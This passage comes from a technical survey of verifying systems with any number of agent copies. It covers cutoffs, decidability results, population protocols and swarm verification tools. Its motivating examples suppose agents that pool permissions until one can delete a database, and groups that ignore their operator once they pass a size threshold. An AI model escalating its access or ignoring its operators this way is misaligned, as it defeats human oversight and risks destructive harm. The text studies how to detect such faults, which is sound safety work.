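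The proof again uses a two-counter machine. One copy becomes the controller, and each counter's value is the number of other copies in a particular state. Adding and subtracting are easy, but the controller can't check that a counter is zero, because it can't detect that nobody has reacted to a message. According to Bloem and colleagues, the controller instead broadcasts a guess. One way to make this work is for a broadcast of "zero" to send every copy in that counter's state to a dead end it can never leave. No copies are lost if the guess is correct, but at least one is if the guess is false.

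False guesses spoil the simulation for a safety question, since a single one may be enough to reach the unsafe state, but they don't spoil it for a liveness question. Suppose the controller restarts the counter machine each time it halts, and the question is whether it can do so forever. The controller has only finitely many copies to lose, so it can make only finitely many false guesses. An endless series of restarts must therefore contain a run without false guesses, and such a run exists only if the counter machine really halts. An algorithm that decides liveness would again solve the halting problem.

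Rendezvous communication is easier to handle. Bloem and colleagues report that both safety and liveness are decidable for it. But many liveness properties hold only if one ignores unfair runs, in which a copy has infinitely many chances to move but takes only finitely many of them. In the database example, this happens when one copy keeps retaking the lock while another waits. German and Sistla proved that in systems with a control process, checking only the fair runs is as hard as the reachability problem for Petri nets. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) lists that problem among those whose running time no fixed tower of exponentials can bound.

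When copies communicate through a store without locks, checking liveness is only a little harder than checking safety. *Model Checking Parameterized Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* (2015) treats one leader with any number of finite-state copies and proves that deciding whether some endless run violates a property is NP-complete. The problem is no harder than this because the leader can't coordinate the copies precisely enough to run a counter machine. In a large crowd, some copy may always answer an old message long after the leader has moved on.

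### Small changes that alter the difficulty

A seemingly minor rule change can make safety much harder to check. In an ordinary rendezvous, a sender has to wait until another copy can receive. *Safety Analysis of Parameterised Networks with Non-Blocking Rendez-Vous* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2023) studies a version in which, if no copy is ready, the sender goes ahead and the message is lost. Java's `notify` command works like this when no thread is waiting. Without a leader, ordinary rendezvous allows both safety and whether all copies can end up in the same state to be decided in polynomial time. Under the changed rule, the safety problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete and the same-state problem becomes undecidable.

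One of the paper's examples suggests why. A copy sends message a when no other copy can receive it, then moves to a new state. If a second copy now sends a, the copy in the new state has to receive it and leave that state. At most one copy can be in that state at a time, so the copies have produced a leader, which they can't do with ordinary rendezvous.

The trick depends on a state in which a copy can both send and receive. Guillou and her co-authors prove that the safety problem can again be solved in polynomial time for wait-only protocols, in which a copy that is waiting for a message can't do anything else. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) extends this result to broadcast, where the general problem is Ackermann-hard. In these protocols, if copies can reach a state in which they act and can also reach some other state, a single run can put copies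 in both. An algorithm can therefore list the reachable states one by one, without tracking which combinations are possible. This is one of the easiest restrictions for a designer to adopt, and many concurrent programs already satisfy it because a waiting thread does nothing else.

Broadcast also becomes much easier to check if it is unreliable. If any copy may miss any message, the sender can't force every copy to react, and the safety problem for anonymous copies can be solved in polynomial time, as *Safety Verification of Parameterized Systems under Release-Acquire* (2021) notes in its survey of earlier results. Lost messages don't make the system safer, because they only add to its possible behaviors.

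Identifiers reverse this gain. *Parameterized Broadcast Networks with Registers* (Guillou, Mascle and Waldburger, 2023) studies unreliable broadcast among copies that start with unique identifiers and can attach them to messages, store those they receive and compare them. If each copy can store only one identifier, the safety problem is NP-complete. With more storage it remains decidable, but its complexity is well above the Ackermann class. It becomes undecidable if a message can carry two identifiers.

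A system without built-in identities may still be able to create them. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2026) considers copies that share a few registers that can each hold any value from an infinite set. If copies may pick arbitrary values, including the same ones, the safety problem is decidable using memory polynomial in the size of the program. If each new value is guaranteed to be unique, the problem is undecidable, even with two shared registers and two private ones per copy.

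The proof uses unique values to elect a leader. Both shared registers start at zero. A copy generates a unique name, checks that the first register is still zero and writes its name there. It then checks that the second register is zero, sets it to one, and rereads the first register. If its name is still there, it is the leader.

Several copies may write their names, but only one can pass the last check. Once one has, any copy that writes its name later will find the second register already set to one and stop, and any copy that wrote its name earlier will find that another name has replaced it. If names were not guaranteed to be unique, two copies might choose the same one and both believe they had won. The winner becomes the leader and can organise the remaining copies into a chain that stores an unlimited queue of messages, which gives the system the power of a Turing machine.

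Fixed neighbours have a similar effect under reliable broadcast. Bloem and colleagues report that the safety problem is generally undecidable if a message reaches only the sender's neighbours and the network can contain arbitrarily long paths, because the copies can use two long chains as counters. The exception is a network in which every copy is connected to every other, because the copies then have no network structure to exploit.

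Limiting path length makes the problem decidable again, but Balasubramanian proves that its difficulty starts at the Ackermann level and rises through an infinite series of complexity classes as the limit increases. *Phase-Bounded Broadcast Networks over Topologies of Communication* (2024) instead limits each copy to a fixed number of phases, each spent either sending or receiving. The problem is decidable with at most two phases and undecidable with more than six.

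### Copies with unlimited memory

Nearly all the copies discussed so far have finitely many local states. If a single copy is a full Turing machine, safety is already undecidable, so the interesting cases are copies with infinitely many states but less power than a Turing machine. Esparza considers copies that each have one counter, which they can increase, decrease and test for zero. One such copy is less powerful than a Turing machine, but two that can coordinate amount to a two-counter machine, which is as powerful as a Turing machine.

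Under broadcast or with a locked store, the copies can produce a leader, which then picks a second one. The two exchange messages and ignore every other copy. If each copy has a counter with no upper limit, the safety problem is then undecidable. It is also undecidable under rendezvous if a leader is present from the start. Real counters have an upper limit, which makes the problem decidable in principle, but a 64-bit counter alone gives each copy about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> local states. An agent that can keep a tally in a file has at least this much memory.

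The result is again different for a store without locks. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* (Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar, 2013) shows that the safety problem remains decidable even when each copy has a stack, a memory of unlimited size in which only the top item is accessible and which can serve as a counter. Deciding it takes an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the template, even if there is a leader. The paper also allows the copies to be Turing machines that run for at most polynomial time, and the problem is then no harder than for finite-state copies with a leader. Without a lock, even a large crowd of these machines can't divide up an exponentially long computation so that each does only a polynomial part of it.

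## How many copies can it take before a new behaviour appears?

The database with a 100-place waiting list fails at 101 copies because its template contains the number 100. A template with only a few simple rules and no large numbers can also work correctly until the group becomes very large.

### A fault that needs 1,024 copies

Suppose agents can pool their permissions. Every copy starts at access level 0. When two copies at the same level meet, one takes over the other's permissions and rises a level. The other becomes "spent" and takes no further part. A copy at level 10 can delete the database, so level 10 is the unsafe state. The template has 12 local states: levels 0 to 10 and "spent".

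We can find how many copies this takes by assigning weight 2<sup>i</sup> to each copy at level i and weight 0 to each spent copy. When two copies at level i meet, their combined weight is 2 · 2<sup>i</sup> = 2<sup>i+1</sup> both before and after, so the total never changes. Each copy starts with weight 1, so n copies always have total weight n. A copy at level 10 has weight 1,024, so producing one takes at least 1,024 copies.

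A group of 1,024 copies can bring one copy to level 10. The copies pool in pairs, leaving 512 at level 1, then 256 at level 2, and so on, until one reaches level 10 after 1,023 meetings. This is certain to happen if copies that can still pool eventually meet. Each meeting uses up one copy, so the meetings eventually stop, which happens only when no two copies share a level below 10. Levels 0 to 9 then hold at most one copy each, with a combined weight of at most 1,023. The group's total weight is 1,024, so at least one copy must be at level 10.

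A developer who tried 10, 100 and 1,000 copies would find all three groups safe. Repeating the trials wouldn't help, because the chance of failure is zero below 1,024 copies. A group of 1,000 always ends with one copy at each of levels 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the other 994 spent, since 1,000 = 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512. The developer would get no warning from recording only whether the database survived, but recording the highest level in each trial would show it rising by one whenever the group doubled.

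The earlier example with ten clearance levels needed only ten copies, because a copy that vouched for another kept its own level and could vouch again. In this example, each promotion uses up a copy, so reaching each level takes twice as many copies as reaching the one below. The fault first appears at 1,048,576 copies if the unsafe level is 20, and at about 8.6 billion if it is 33.

### Finding the fault without running any copies

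The polynomial-time algorithm by German and Sistla finds this fault almost immediately. It builds a list of the states that copies can reach, starting with only the initial state. In each round, it adds any new state that a copy can enter from a listed state, either by itself or by meeting another copy in the same or another listed state. It stops when a round adds nothing, so it needs no more rounds than the template has states.

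In the example, the first round adds level 1 and "spent", the second adds level 2, and the tenth adds level 10. By contrast, a model checker that fully explored the group of 1,024 copies would have to check about 2.3 billion reachable combinations, even if it tracked only how many copies were in each state.

The algorithm works without counting how many copies it takes to reach a state, because the supply of copies is unlimited and there is no leader. If one group can put a copy in state p and another can put a copy in state q, a larger group can do both in turn. The copy in p can then meet the copy in q.

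The algorithm can also prove safety, because no copy can enter a state missing from the finished list. The first copy to do so would have to get there from listed states, and the algorithm would already have added that state. For example, if copies at level 6 could no longer pool their permissions, the list would end at level 6, which would prove the database safe from any number of copies.

Esparza derives the same procedure from an older algorithm by Karp and Miller, which uses a special symbol for "arbitrarily many copies". In a crowd without a leader, each state on the list can hold arbitrarily many copies and every other state holds none, so the algorithm only has to store the list.

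Oddly, this makes it easier to answer the question for every group size than for one. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that checking most properties of a single fixed group is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known algorithm may need exponential time. The fixed case is harder because the algorithm has to track a limited supply of copies. The advantage disappears if the question requires exact counting, since deciding whether some group can reach a point where exactly one copy is in a given state is as hard as the Petri net reachability problem from the previous section.

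The algorithm also limits how many copies the first failure can require. The initial state needs one copy. A state added in the first round needs at most two, because two copies have to meet. Each later round at most doubles the number, because each of the two copies that meet may need its own group to reach its state. A state added in round r needs at most 2<sup>r</sup> copies. Every round before the last adds at least one state, so if a template with |Q| states can fail at all, it can do so with 2<sup>|Q|−1</sup> copies or fewer.

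For 12 states this limit is 2,048 copies, within a factor of two of the example, so no limit for templates in general can be much lower. The limit is also a cutoff that one can calculate from the template, but it doesn't help with testing because for 50 states it is about 563 trillion copies. The algorithm needs at most 50 rounds for a template of that size.

Some failures require copies in several states at once. *Lower Bounds on the State Complexity of Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and Leroux, 2021) shows that 3<sup>n</sup> copies are enough to have at least one copy in every reachable state of an n-state template at the same moment. Each step of the proof adds a new state by combining three groups of the previous size. Two groups supply the pair that produces the new state, and the third keeps the old states filled. For 12 states the bound is 531,441 copies, although the permissions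 example needs only 2,047.

### When small trials and large-scale equations both mislead

Chemists who design reactions also rely on checking small populations of molecules, because a test tube holds far more than a computer can simulate. In *Population-Induced Phase Transitions and the Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks*, Lathrop, Lutz and colleagues (2019) constructed a system for which this approach fails.

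The molecules rise through levels as the agents do, but each meeting turns the second molecule blue (below level 34) or red (at level 34 or above) instead of using it up. A red molecule turns every blue molecule it meets red. With fewer than 2<sup>34</sup> molecules, about 17 billion, no red molecule appears and almost the whole population ends up blue. With 2<sup>34</sup> or more, red molecules appear and turn all the blue ones red. This happens whatever the reaction speeds and the order of meetings.

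Lathrop and colleagues then added a reaction in which a molecule at the top level, 67, turns red molecules blue. The population now ends up blue below 2<sup>34</sup>, red from there up to 2<sup>67</sup> (about 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>), and blue again above that. They tried four ways of checking the system:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Worked with 10<sup>7</sup> molecules and predicted blue, but crashed with 10<sup>8</sup> |
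| Model checking | Confirmed blue for 100 molecules, but ran out of memory with 400 |
| Mean-field limit | Predicted blue |
| Computer-checked proof | Established the correct colour in all three ranges |

The mean-field limit is the set of equations for the fraction of molecules of each kind as the total number of molecules goes to infinity. Its prediction is correct for populations above the second threshold, but realistic experiments fall between the two thresholds, where the population turns red. Small simulations also agree with the equations, so someone who relied on that agreement would be wrong about every population that anyone was likely to use.

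The proof holds at every size because it uses the conserved weight instead of listing the states. It took more human effort than running a model checker, since Lathrop and colleagues had to choose the intermediate steps for the proof software to connect.

### When the whole group has to settle on an answer

A single copy at level 10 is enough to cause harm in the permissions example, whereas the whole population changes colour in the chemical system. Population protocols are the standard model for this second kind of outcome, which is collective. Dana Angluin and colleagues introduced them in 2004 to describe networks of simple mobile sensors. In a population protocol, identical copies with finitely many states meet in random pairs, and each state corresponds to the answer "yes" or "no". The protocol decides a question if all the copies eventually give the correct answer and never change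 it, a condition called stable consensus.

Czerner and colleagues turn the doubling rules into such a protocol by letting a copy at the top level raise every copy it meets to that level. If the top level is 10, the protocol determines whether the group has at least 1,024 members. It needs 12 states, while a more obvious design, in which each copy stores a running total, needs 1,025.

Angluin and colleagues also worked out exactly which questions population protocols can decide. Those about the number of copies alone are combinations of thresholds, such as "at least 1,024", and remainders, such as "an even number". Beyond some number of copies, which can be enormous, the answer to any such question either stays the same or repeats in a regular cycle as copies are added.

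*Leaderless Population Protocols Decide Double-exponential Thresholds* (Czerner, 2022) proves that for every n, some protocol with O(n) states, meaning at most a fixed multiple of n, decides whether at least k copies are present, for some k of at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. Adding a fixed number of states can therefore square the threshold, whereas an extra state in the doubling protocol only doubles it.

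This is consistent with the limit of 2<sup>|Q|−1</sup> copies, because that limit concerns whether one copy can ever enter a given state. In the doubling protocol, a copy can reach level 10 only if at least 1,024 copies are present, so reaching that level proves the group is at least that large. A protocol that relies on such proof can't have a threshold above 2<sup>|Q|−1</sup>, because that many copies are always enough to reach the state in question. In Czerner's protocol, no state proves that the group has reached the threshold. Copies in a group far below the threshold may answer "yes" for a while, but the group can keep that answer forever only if it has reached the threshold.

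Checking whether any copy ever enters a state therefore can't reveal this kind of change. Suppose copies that answer "yes" ignore their operator. Smaller groups might ignore the operator briefly and then recover, while a group above the threshold would eventually ignore the operator permanently. Trials of smaller groups would show the behaviour but not that it can become permanent.

### Counting by repeated squaring

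The protocol counts with registers. Each register is a state, and its value is the number of copies in that state. As with the counters in the previous section, the hard part is testing for zero, because copies that meet in pairs can't detect that a state is empty.

Richard Lipton solved this problem in 1976 for a related model by giving each register a partner and keeping the sum of the two fixed at some number N. The register is then empty exactly when its partner holds N copies. A protocol that can count to N can therefore check for those N copies instead of having to detect an absence.

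A register that can be tested for zero works like a digit with values from 0 to N. Two such registers work like a two-digit number with (N + 1)<sup>2</sup> values, so the protocol can use them to count to (N + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The next level can then use registers of that size, and the process repeats. Each level takes four registers, two for the digits and two for their partners. Czerner starts with N = 1, so the register sizes at the first five levels are 1, 4, 25, 676 and 458,329. The protocol's threshold is about 918,000 copies with five levels, about 420 billion with six and about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> with seven.

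This counting has to be directed, but the copies have no leader. Copies that meet in pairs can't rule out having two leaders at once, but they can eventually reduce the number to one by having one leader step down whenever two meet. Czerner's protocol fills several coordinating roles this way. No copy can tell when these reductions are complete, so the counting may begin with the wrong numbers in the registers.

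The protocol therefore keeps checking the registers and restarts if it finds too many copies in one. A restart redistributes the copies arbitrarily. If the group is large enough, some distribution fills every level correctly, and once the protocol has accepted it, no later check can fail. If the group is too small, no such distribution exists, and any "yes" is eventually followed by another restart.

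Thresholds can't grow much faster than this. Czerner and colleagues prove that if a leaderless protocol with n states decides whether at least k copies are present, then k is at most 2<sup>(2n+2)!</sup>. They show that some group of at most 2<sup>(2n+2)!</sup> copies keeps its answer no matter how many times a certain batch of copies is added. If this group were below the threshold, it would answer "no", and so would arbitrarily large groups, which can't happen in a correct protocol. The group must therefore contain at least k copies, which gives the limit on k. According to Czerner, Jérôme Leroux later proved a similar double-exponential limit for protocols with leaders.

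### How long the copies need

A threshold matters in practice only if the new behaviour can appear in a reasonable time. In the permissions example with exactly 1,024 copies, the last step requires the only two copies at level 9 to meet. If pairs meet at random, this step alone takes about 524,000 meetings on average, or about 1,000 for each copy. A trial with 1,024 copies that stopped after 100 meetings per copy would usually miss the fault. Much larger groups have spare copies, so they don't have to wait for one particular pair to meet.

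According to Czerner's summary of known results, m copies can decide which of two options has a majority within about m<sup>2</sup> meetings, up to a constant factor. One general construction needs about m<sup>2</sup> log m meetings to decide any question that population protocols can decide. A later one needs only about m<sup>2</sup> and also uses few states. With a leader, the number of meetings can fall to m times a power of log m. Ignoring constant factors, m<sup>2</sup> meetings come to about 2,000 per copy in a group of 1,000, and two million per copy in a group of a million. Software agents that exchange messages quickly could manage 2,000 meetings each, so thresholds in the thousands are a realistic possibility.

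The double-exponential protocol is much less practical. Czerner proves that it eventually settles on the right answer but gives no running time. Because it restarts until the copies happen to fall into a suitable distribution, it may take extremely long even for moderately sized groups. It also saves no states at realistic sizes. With five levels, its registers alone account for 42 states, since each also has to record a "yes" or "no", while the doubling protocol reaches a threshold of 1,048,576 with 22 states in total. For any number of agents that someone might deploy, doubling is the more plausible way for a small template to hide a large threshold.

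Both protocols were designed to make the threshold as high as possible. The theorems show that such templates exist, but not how common they are among templates written for other purposes. For the exclusive-access protocols in the earlier section, checking groups of two copies was enough, which suggests that the faults in many ordinary designs appear with only a few copies.

Lathrop and colleagues nevertheless warn that their mechanism is simple enough to be hidden in a larger system, by accident or by malice. The doubling rules require only a step in which two equals combine into something stronger, and they work without a counter or any knowledge of the group's size. Agents take such a step when they merge budgets, votes or access rights.

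## How have these methods been applied to robot swarms and agents with neural networks?

Since 2013, Panagiotis Kouvaros, Alessio Lomuscio and several co-authors have turned results of this kind into software for checking multi-agent systems. Their main examples are robot swarms, groups of identical robots that each follow a few simple rules. In 2024, Kouvaros and two other co-authors extended the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network.

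### A template, an environment and what an agent knows

Models in this line of work combine copies of a template with one environment, an automaton with its own rules that represents whatever the copies share. The environment is a leader in the sense used in earlier sections. A copy can take private actions, which affect only itself, and shared ones. In the first version of the model, Kouvaros and Lomuscio let copies share an action only if all of them took it at once. Their *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* added actions that a single copy shares with the environment, which are needed to model a copy taking a lock.

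Their example uses trains instead of database agents and a tunnel instead of the lock. Each train is either waiting, in the tunnel, or away, and a controller shows a green or red light. A waiting train may enter if the light is green. The light turns red when the train enters and green again when it leaves. A train that is away can return to waiting at any time, which is a private move.

The properties can also be about what an agent knows. An agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every reachable global state in which the agent has the same local state as now. For the trains, the property is that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is. For the database, the matching property would be that whenever an agent is in the state "writing", it knows that no other agent is.

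The cutoff theorem's one condition is that whenever a single copy is ready for a shared action, possibly after some private moves, the environment is ready for it too. The tool MCMAS-P tests this on an instance with one copy. If the condition holds, the environment can't switch from one copy to another until it returns to its earlier state. This lets one shorten a long run by removing the steps in which the environment interacts with the other copies and returns to that state, much as the small ring left out the token's hops. The cutoff is then the number of copies that the property mentions, or two if it mentions only one.

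The train property mentions two trains, so checking two is enough. MCMAS-P tested the condition and checked the two trains in under 0.1 seconds. The same model checker took much longer with larger groups:

| Trains | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | under 1 second |
| 20 | about 11.5 million | 3 seconds |
| 40 | 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 128 seconds |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 22 minutes |
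| 80 | not completed | over an hour |

"Cutoff" has a stricter meaning here than in the earlier sections, because one number must settle every property that mentions a given number of copies. Some systems have no such number. Kouvaros and Lomuscio construct one in which each trip a copy makes to a certain state requires another copy to have moved into a dead end first, so with n copies, one copy can make at most n − 1 trips. The property "no copy ever makes 100 trips" holds for up to 100 copies but fails for 101, and the same reasoning applies to any other number of trips.

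### The alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm is meant to keep a swarm together. Each robot has a short-range radio and counts as connected if enough other robots are nearby. A connected robot moves straight ahead. If it loses the connection, it turns around and keeps going until it is connected again, then makes a random quarter turn.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) models a robot swarm on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves on the right reappears on the left. All robots start on the same square, and each may set off in any of four directions. The property to be verified is that every robot knows it will be connected infinitely often.

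The condition used for the trains doesn't cover this system, so MCMAS-P searches for a cutoff. It first builds an abstract model that contains the robots named in the property and one abstract agent for all the others. The abstract agent records which local states at least one of the others occupies, but not how many robots are in each. If the property holds in this model, it holds for every larger group. If it fails there, it may still hold for real groups, because the model also allows runs that no real group can produce. The tool then looks for a number c such that c real robots can reproduce the relevant behaviour of an abstract model with c − 1 real robots. Additional robots must also never block a step that all robots have to take together. The search for c may never end.

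Computing a cutoff for the alpha algorithm took about nine minutes and gave a value of three. The instance with three robots has 177,243 reachable states, and checking it took 15 seconds. Checking five robots took 197 seconds, and the tool timed out with seven.

The property fails for one robot, holds for two and fails for three, so a developer who had tested only a pair would have concluded that the algorithm works. Because three is a cutoff, the property also fails for every larger number. In the three-robot failure, two robots go east and stay connected, while the third goes west, finds itself alone, turns round and follows them. All three move at the same speed, so the third stays two squares behind forever. According to Kouvaros and Lomuscio, Dixon and colleagues had already found this failure for three robots in 2012.

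The model can't represent robots colliding or getting in each other's way, so "any number of robots" here means any number on 25 squares.

### Computing how many robots a behaviour needs

Some swarms are supposed to work only above a minimum size, so their designers need an emergence threshold, a number of robots at and above which the desired property holds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* shows how to compute, for a given property, a size from which the property either always holds or always fails. One ordinary check at that size then shows which of the two is true. Unlike the search for a cutoff, this procedure always finishes, because it deals with one property at a time.

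The procedure again starts from an abstract model that records which states the other robots occupy. It lists the model's possible runs, cutting each one off once it has repeated a cycle more times than the property can distinguish, and counts how many robots each run needs. For example, if one robot has entered a state and robots must leave that state in two different ways in the next step, the run needs one more robot. The swarm size to check is the largest of these counts plus the number of robots that the property mentions.

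Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply this to the beta algorithm, a relative of alpha in which a robot also considers whether its neighbours can still detect a robot it has lost. The property is that every robot knows the whole swarm will eventually be connected and stay connected. For a 5 × 5 grid, the calculation gives 16 robots as the swarm size to check. The property fails at that size, so it fails for every larger swarm. This example is weaker evidence than the one for alpha because the paper has no implementation and gives no run time for the 16-robot check, even though the tool for alpha ran out of time at seven robots. The example also sets beta's threshold to zero. Under the rules as stated, a robot then never turns back for a lost neighbour, so the failure is unsurprising.

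Many swarm algorithms rely on chance. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018) studies swarms whose robots choose actions at random with known probabilities. The properties it checks have the form "within k steps this happens with probability at least p". The abstract model assumes that each action some robot could take at a given step is taken by at least one robot, which is almost certain in a large enough swarm.

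Let y be the probability of the desired outcome in the abstract model. If y is greater than the required probability p, the property has an emergence threshold. The method finds one by calculating the chance that at least one robot in the swarm follows each of the routes open to a single robot, so that every route is covered. The threshold is a swarm size at which this chance, multiplied by y, reaches p. Suppose there are two equally likely routes, and the outcome is certain if robots take both. The probability that all M robots take the same route is 2 × (1/2)<sup>M</sup>. This is about 1.6% for seven robots and 0.8% for eight, so eight robots are enough to reach 99%.

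In the main example, robots start in one corner of a grid and have to visit every cell. Each cell stores a number that rises when robots visit it, and a robot moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number, choosing at random if several are equal. Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated these thresholds:

| Required probability that every cell is visited | 3 × 3 grid, within 7 steps | 5 × 5 grid, within 13 steps |
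|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 robots | 70 robots |
| 50% | 20 | 85 |
| 75% | 26 | 105 |
| 95% | 38 | 145 |
| 99% | 51 | 183 |

A move takes three steps, so these limits leave just enough time to reach and mark the farthest cell. A big enough swarm is therefore almost sure to cover the grid in the shortest possible time. Smaller swarms may do this too, because the calculation requires robots to take every route, which is more than the task needs. For a 10 × 10 grid with a limit of 31 steps, the tool took four seconds to establish that a threshold exists but ran out of time before finding one.

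### Swarms with faulty or departing members

All copies in these models follow their template perfectly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask what share of faulty members a swarm can tolerate in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*. They create a second template by adding faults to the first. For example, a true-or-false value may flip, a number may be one too high, or a direction may get stuck. A faulty robot can misbehave at any step but doesn't have to.

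The difficulty is checking swarms of every size while keeping the share of faulty robots fixed. The method adds a starting phase in which the environment admits robots in a repeating pattern, such as three working robots and then one faulty one. The resulting system again has one template and any number of copies, so MCMAS-P can check it.

In the alpha algorithm, the faults affected the robots' direction, their detection of neighbours and their switching between modes. The working robots still satisfied the connection property when one robot in four was faulty, but not when one in three was. The paper summarises this as tolerance of any faulty share below 33%, but the method only tests shares of the form 1/n, where n is a whole number, so it doesn't directly test 30%.

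This seems to contradict the 2015 result, in which the same property failed without any faults. A likely reason is that the robots in the 2017 model start out connected and, between them, head in all four directions. That rules out the start with two robots going east and one going west, so the tolerance of one in four may depend on how the robots start.

Agents may also join or leave a swarm. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that no algorithm can check all such systems. For a restricted class, they add two states to the template, "not yet joined" and "left", and treat joining and leaving as ordinary moves. Checking the system for every number of these copies then covers every pattern of arrivals and departures, if only finitely many agents ever join.

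In their version of the train example, two trains are still never in the tunnel together. But a red light is no longer guaranteed to turn green again, because a train that leaves the system while in the tunnel keeps the light red forever, just as a crashed copy can keep the database locked.

### Probability bounds for any number of copies

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents a method for systems that combine chance with an unpredictable order of moves. The method bounds the probability of an outcome for groups of every size. Like the abstract model for the alpha algorithm, it records only which states are occupied, not how many copies are in each, despite the name "counter abstraction".

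The method calculates the highest probability of the outcome across every order in which the copies might move. If this probability is at most 10% in the abstract model, for example, it is at most 10% in every larger group. A higher value is inconclusive, since the abstract model may contain runs that no real group can produce.

In one example, transmitters send messages to a receiver over four radio channels, and jammers block channels of their choice. A transmission succeeds with probability 80% on a free channel and 30% on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. With six messages to send, the tool calculated a probability of at most 0.26% that they do not all get through within 45 rounds, however many jammers there are. The bound holds for any number of jammers because the worst they can do is jam all four channels in every round, and 0.26% is the chance of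 fewer than six successes in 45 attempts at 30% each. With 14 messages, the bound rises to about 51%. The 14-message model had about 1.1 million states, and the tool built and checked it in under five minutes.

In another example, no useful bound exists. Robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that can be off by up to two units either way, with all five readings equally likely. A robot stops when its sensor reads 20 or more and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, one of the five possible readings is 20, which would be a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm there is 20% with one sensor, 79% with seven, and close to 100% in a large group. The abstract model gives a bound of 100%. Lomuscio and Pirovano checked groups with one to seven sensors and found that the probability of stopping in the wrong place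 rises with each added sensor. If any copy's mistake can trigger the whole group, a larger group is less safe even though each copy is as reliable as before.

### A neural network that perceives and a program that acts

In all the models so far, the template's rules were written by hand. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, uses a neural network for part of them. Each agent's local state has a private part, such as its health, and a percept, which the network computes from the situation. An ordinary program lists the actions that each percept allows.

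In each step, all agents act at the same time. Each takes one of its allowed actions, its private state changes according to fixed rules, and the network produces a new percept. The properties cover a fixed number of steps, because without such a limit the problem is undecidable even for a known number of agents. Since every agent acts in every step, the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the group, so these properties can include deadlines, unlike those in the ring theorems.

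The example is a guarding game, a simple conflict between individual and common interests. A colony needs at least one guard at every step. In the version that Kouvaros and colleagues tested, agents start with a health of 3 and can have at most 4. Guarding lowers an agent's health by 2. Resting raises it by 1 if another agent is guarding, but if nobody is, every agent loses 3. An agent dies when its health reaches 0.

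The network takes an agent's health as input and outputs whether the agent volunteers. It has two hidden layers of four neurons each and was trained by reinforcement learning in games among four agents that all used it. The program lets volunteers guard or rest, while other agents can only rest.

One question was whether two agents can both be alive after k steps. The answer depends on the size of the group because of the rules of the game. The table lists the agents' health if they take turns guarding, assuming the network volunteers at a health of 3 or 4.

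| After step | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 3 | at least one is dead | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | | 1, 4, 3 |
| 5 | | 2, 2, 4 |

After two steps, each agent in the pair has a health of 2. Guarding would kill either of them, and without a guard both die. Three agents have more time to recover. After step 5 they are back where they were after step 2 and can repeat the cycle.

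The verification agrees with this calculation. For two steps, the emergence threshold is two agents, and for three, four and five steps it is three. To find these thresholds, the method looks for the smallest group that can reproduce everything an abstract model of larger groups can do in k steps. This group had two agents for k = 2 and three for the longer runs, so no larger group needed checking. Kouvaros and colleagues checked some anyway, to measure how the cost grows:

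| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.46 s | 5.49 s | 61.47 s |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 133.28 s |
| 4 | 0.53 s | 1.19 s | 2.31 s | 4.28 s |
| 5 | 1.15 s | 3.41 s | 17.74 s | 95.83 s |
| 6 | 5.09 s | 17.58 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The thresholds mean only that survival is possible if the agents choose well. A safety guarantee would have to cover every choice the program allows. Kouvaros and colleagues also tested whether the agents survive whatever they choose, and this property failed after a single step, because volunteers may all decide to rest and a loss of 3 then kills everyone. Adding agents doesn't help, so this property has no emergence threshold. These checks used the abstract model and took longer. One for three agents and five steps took 37 minutes, and those for three agents and six steps exceeded the one-hour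 limit.

These times are for a network with eight hidden neurons. Language models have billions of parameters, so nobody could currently check them this way.

### Seeing which actions were taken, but not how many agents took them

The result for three agents extends to 5,000 because of an assumption about what agents can observe. An agent's next state may depend on its own action and on the set of actions that agents took in that step, but not on who took each action or how many did. The set is {guard, rest} whether one agent guards and two rest or 1,000 guard and 4,000 rest.

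We can therefore divide 5,000 agents into three squads and have every member of a squad do what one of the three agents in the table did. At each step one squad guards and the others rest, so each agent observes the same set of actions as the agent it copies, and its health changes in the same way. In general, a copy that imitates another copy does not affect the other agents. This is why larger groups can do everything smaller ones can, and why an abstract model can record which states are occupied without counting the agents in each.

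The argument fails if the number of agents affects how each one fares. For example, if the resting agents shared one supply of food, each would recover more slowly as more of them rested. A squad of 1,667 would then fare worse than the single agent it imitates, and checking three agents would no longer establish the result for 5,000.

The grid-covering example shows how this assumption can affect a model of a familiar algorithm. In the code that Lomuscio and Pirovano print, a cell's number rises by one in a step whether one robot marks it or ten do. If each robot added one, the numbers would depend on the size of the swarm, and the robots' routes might too.

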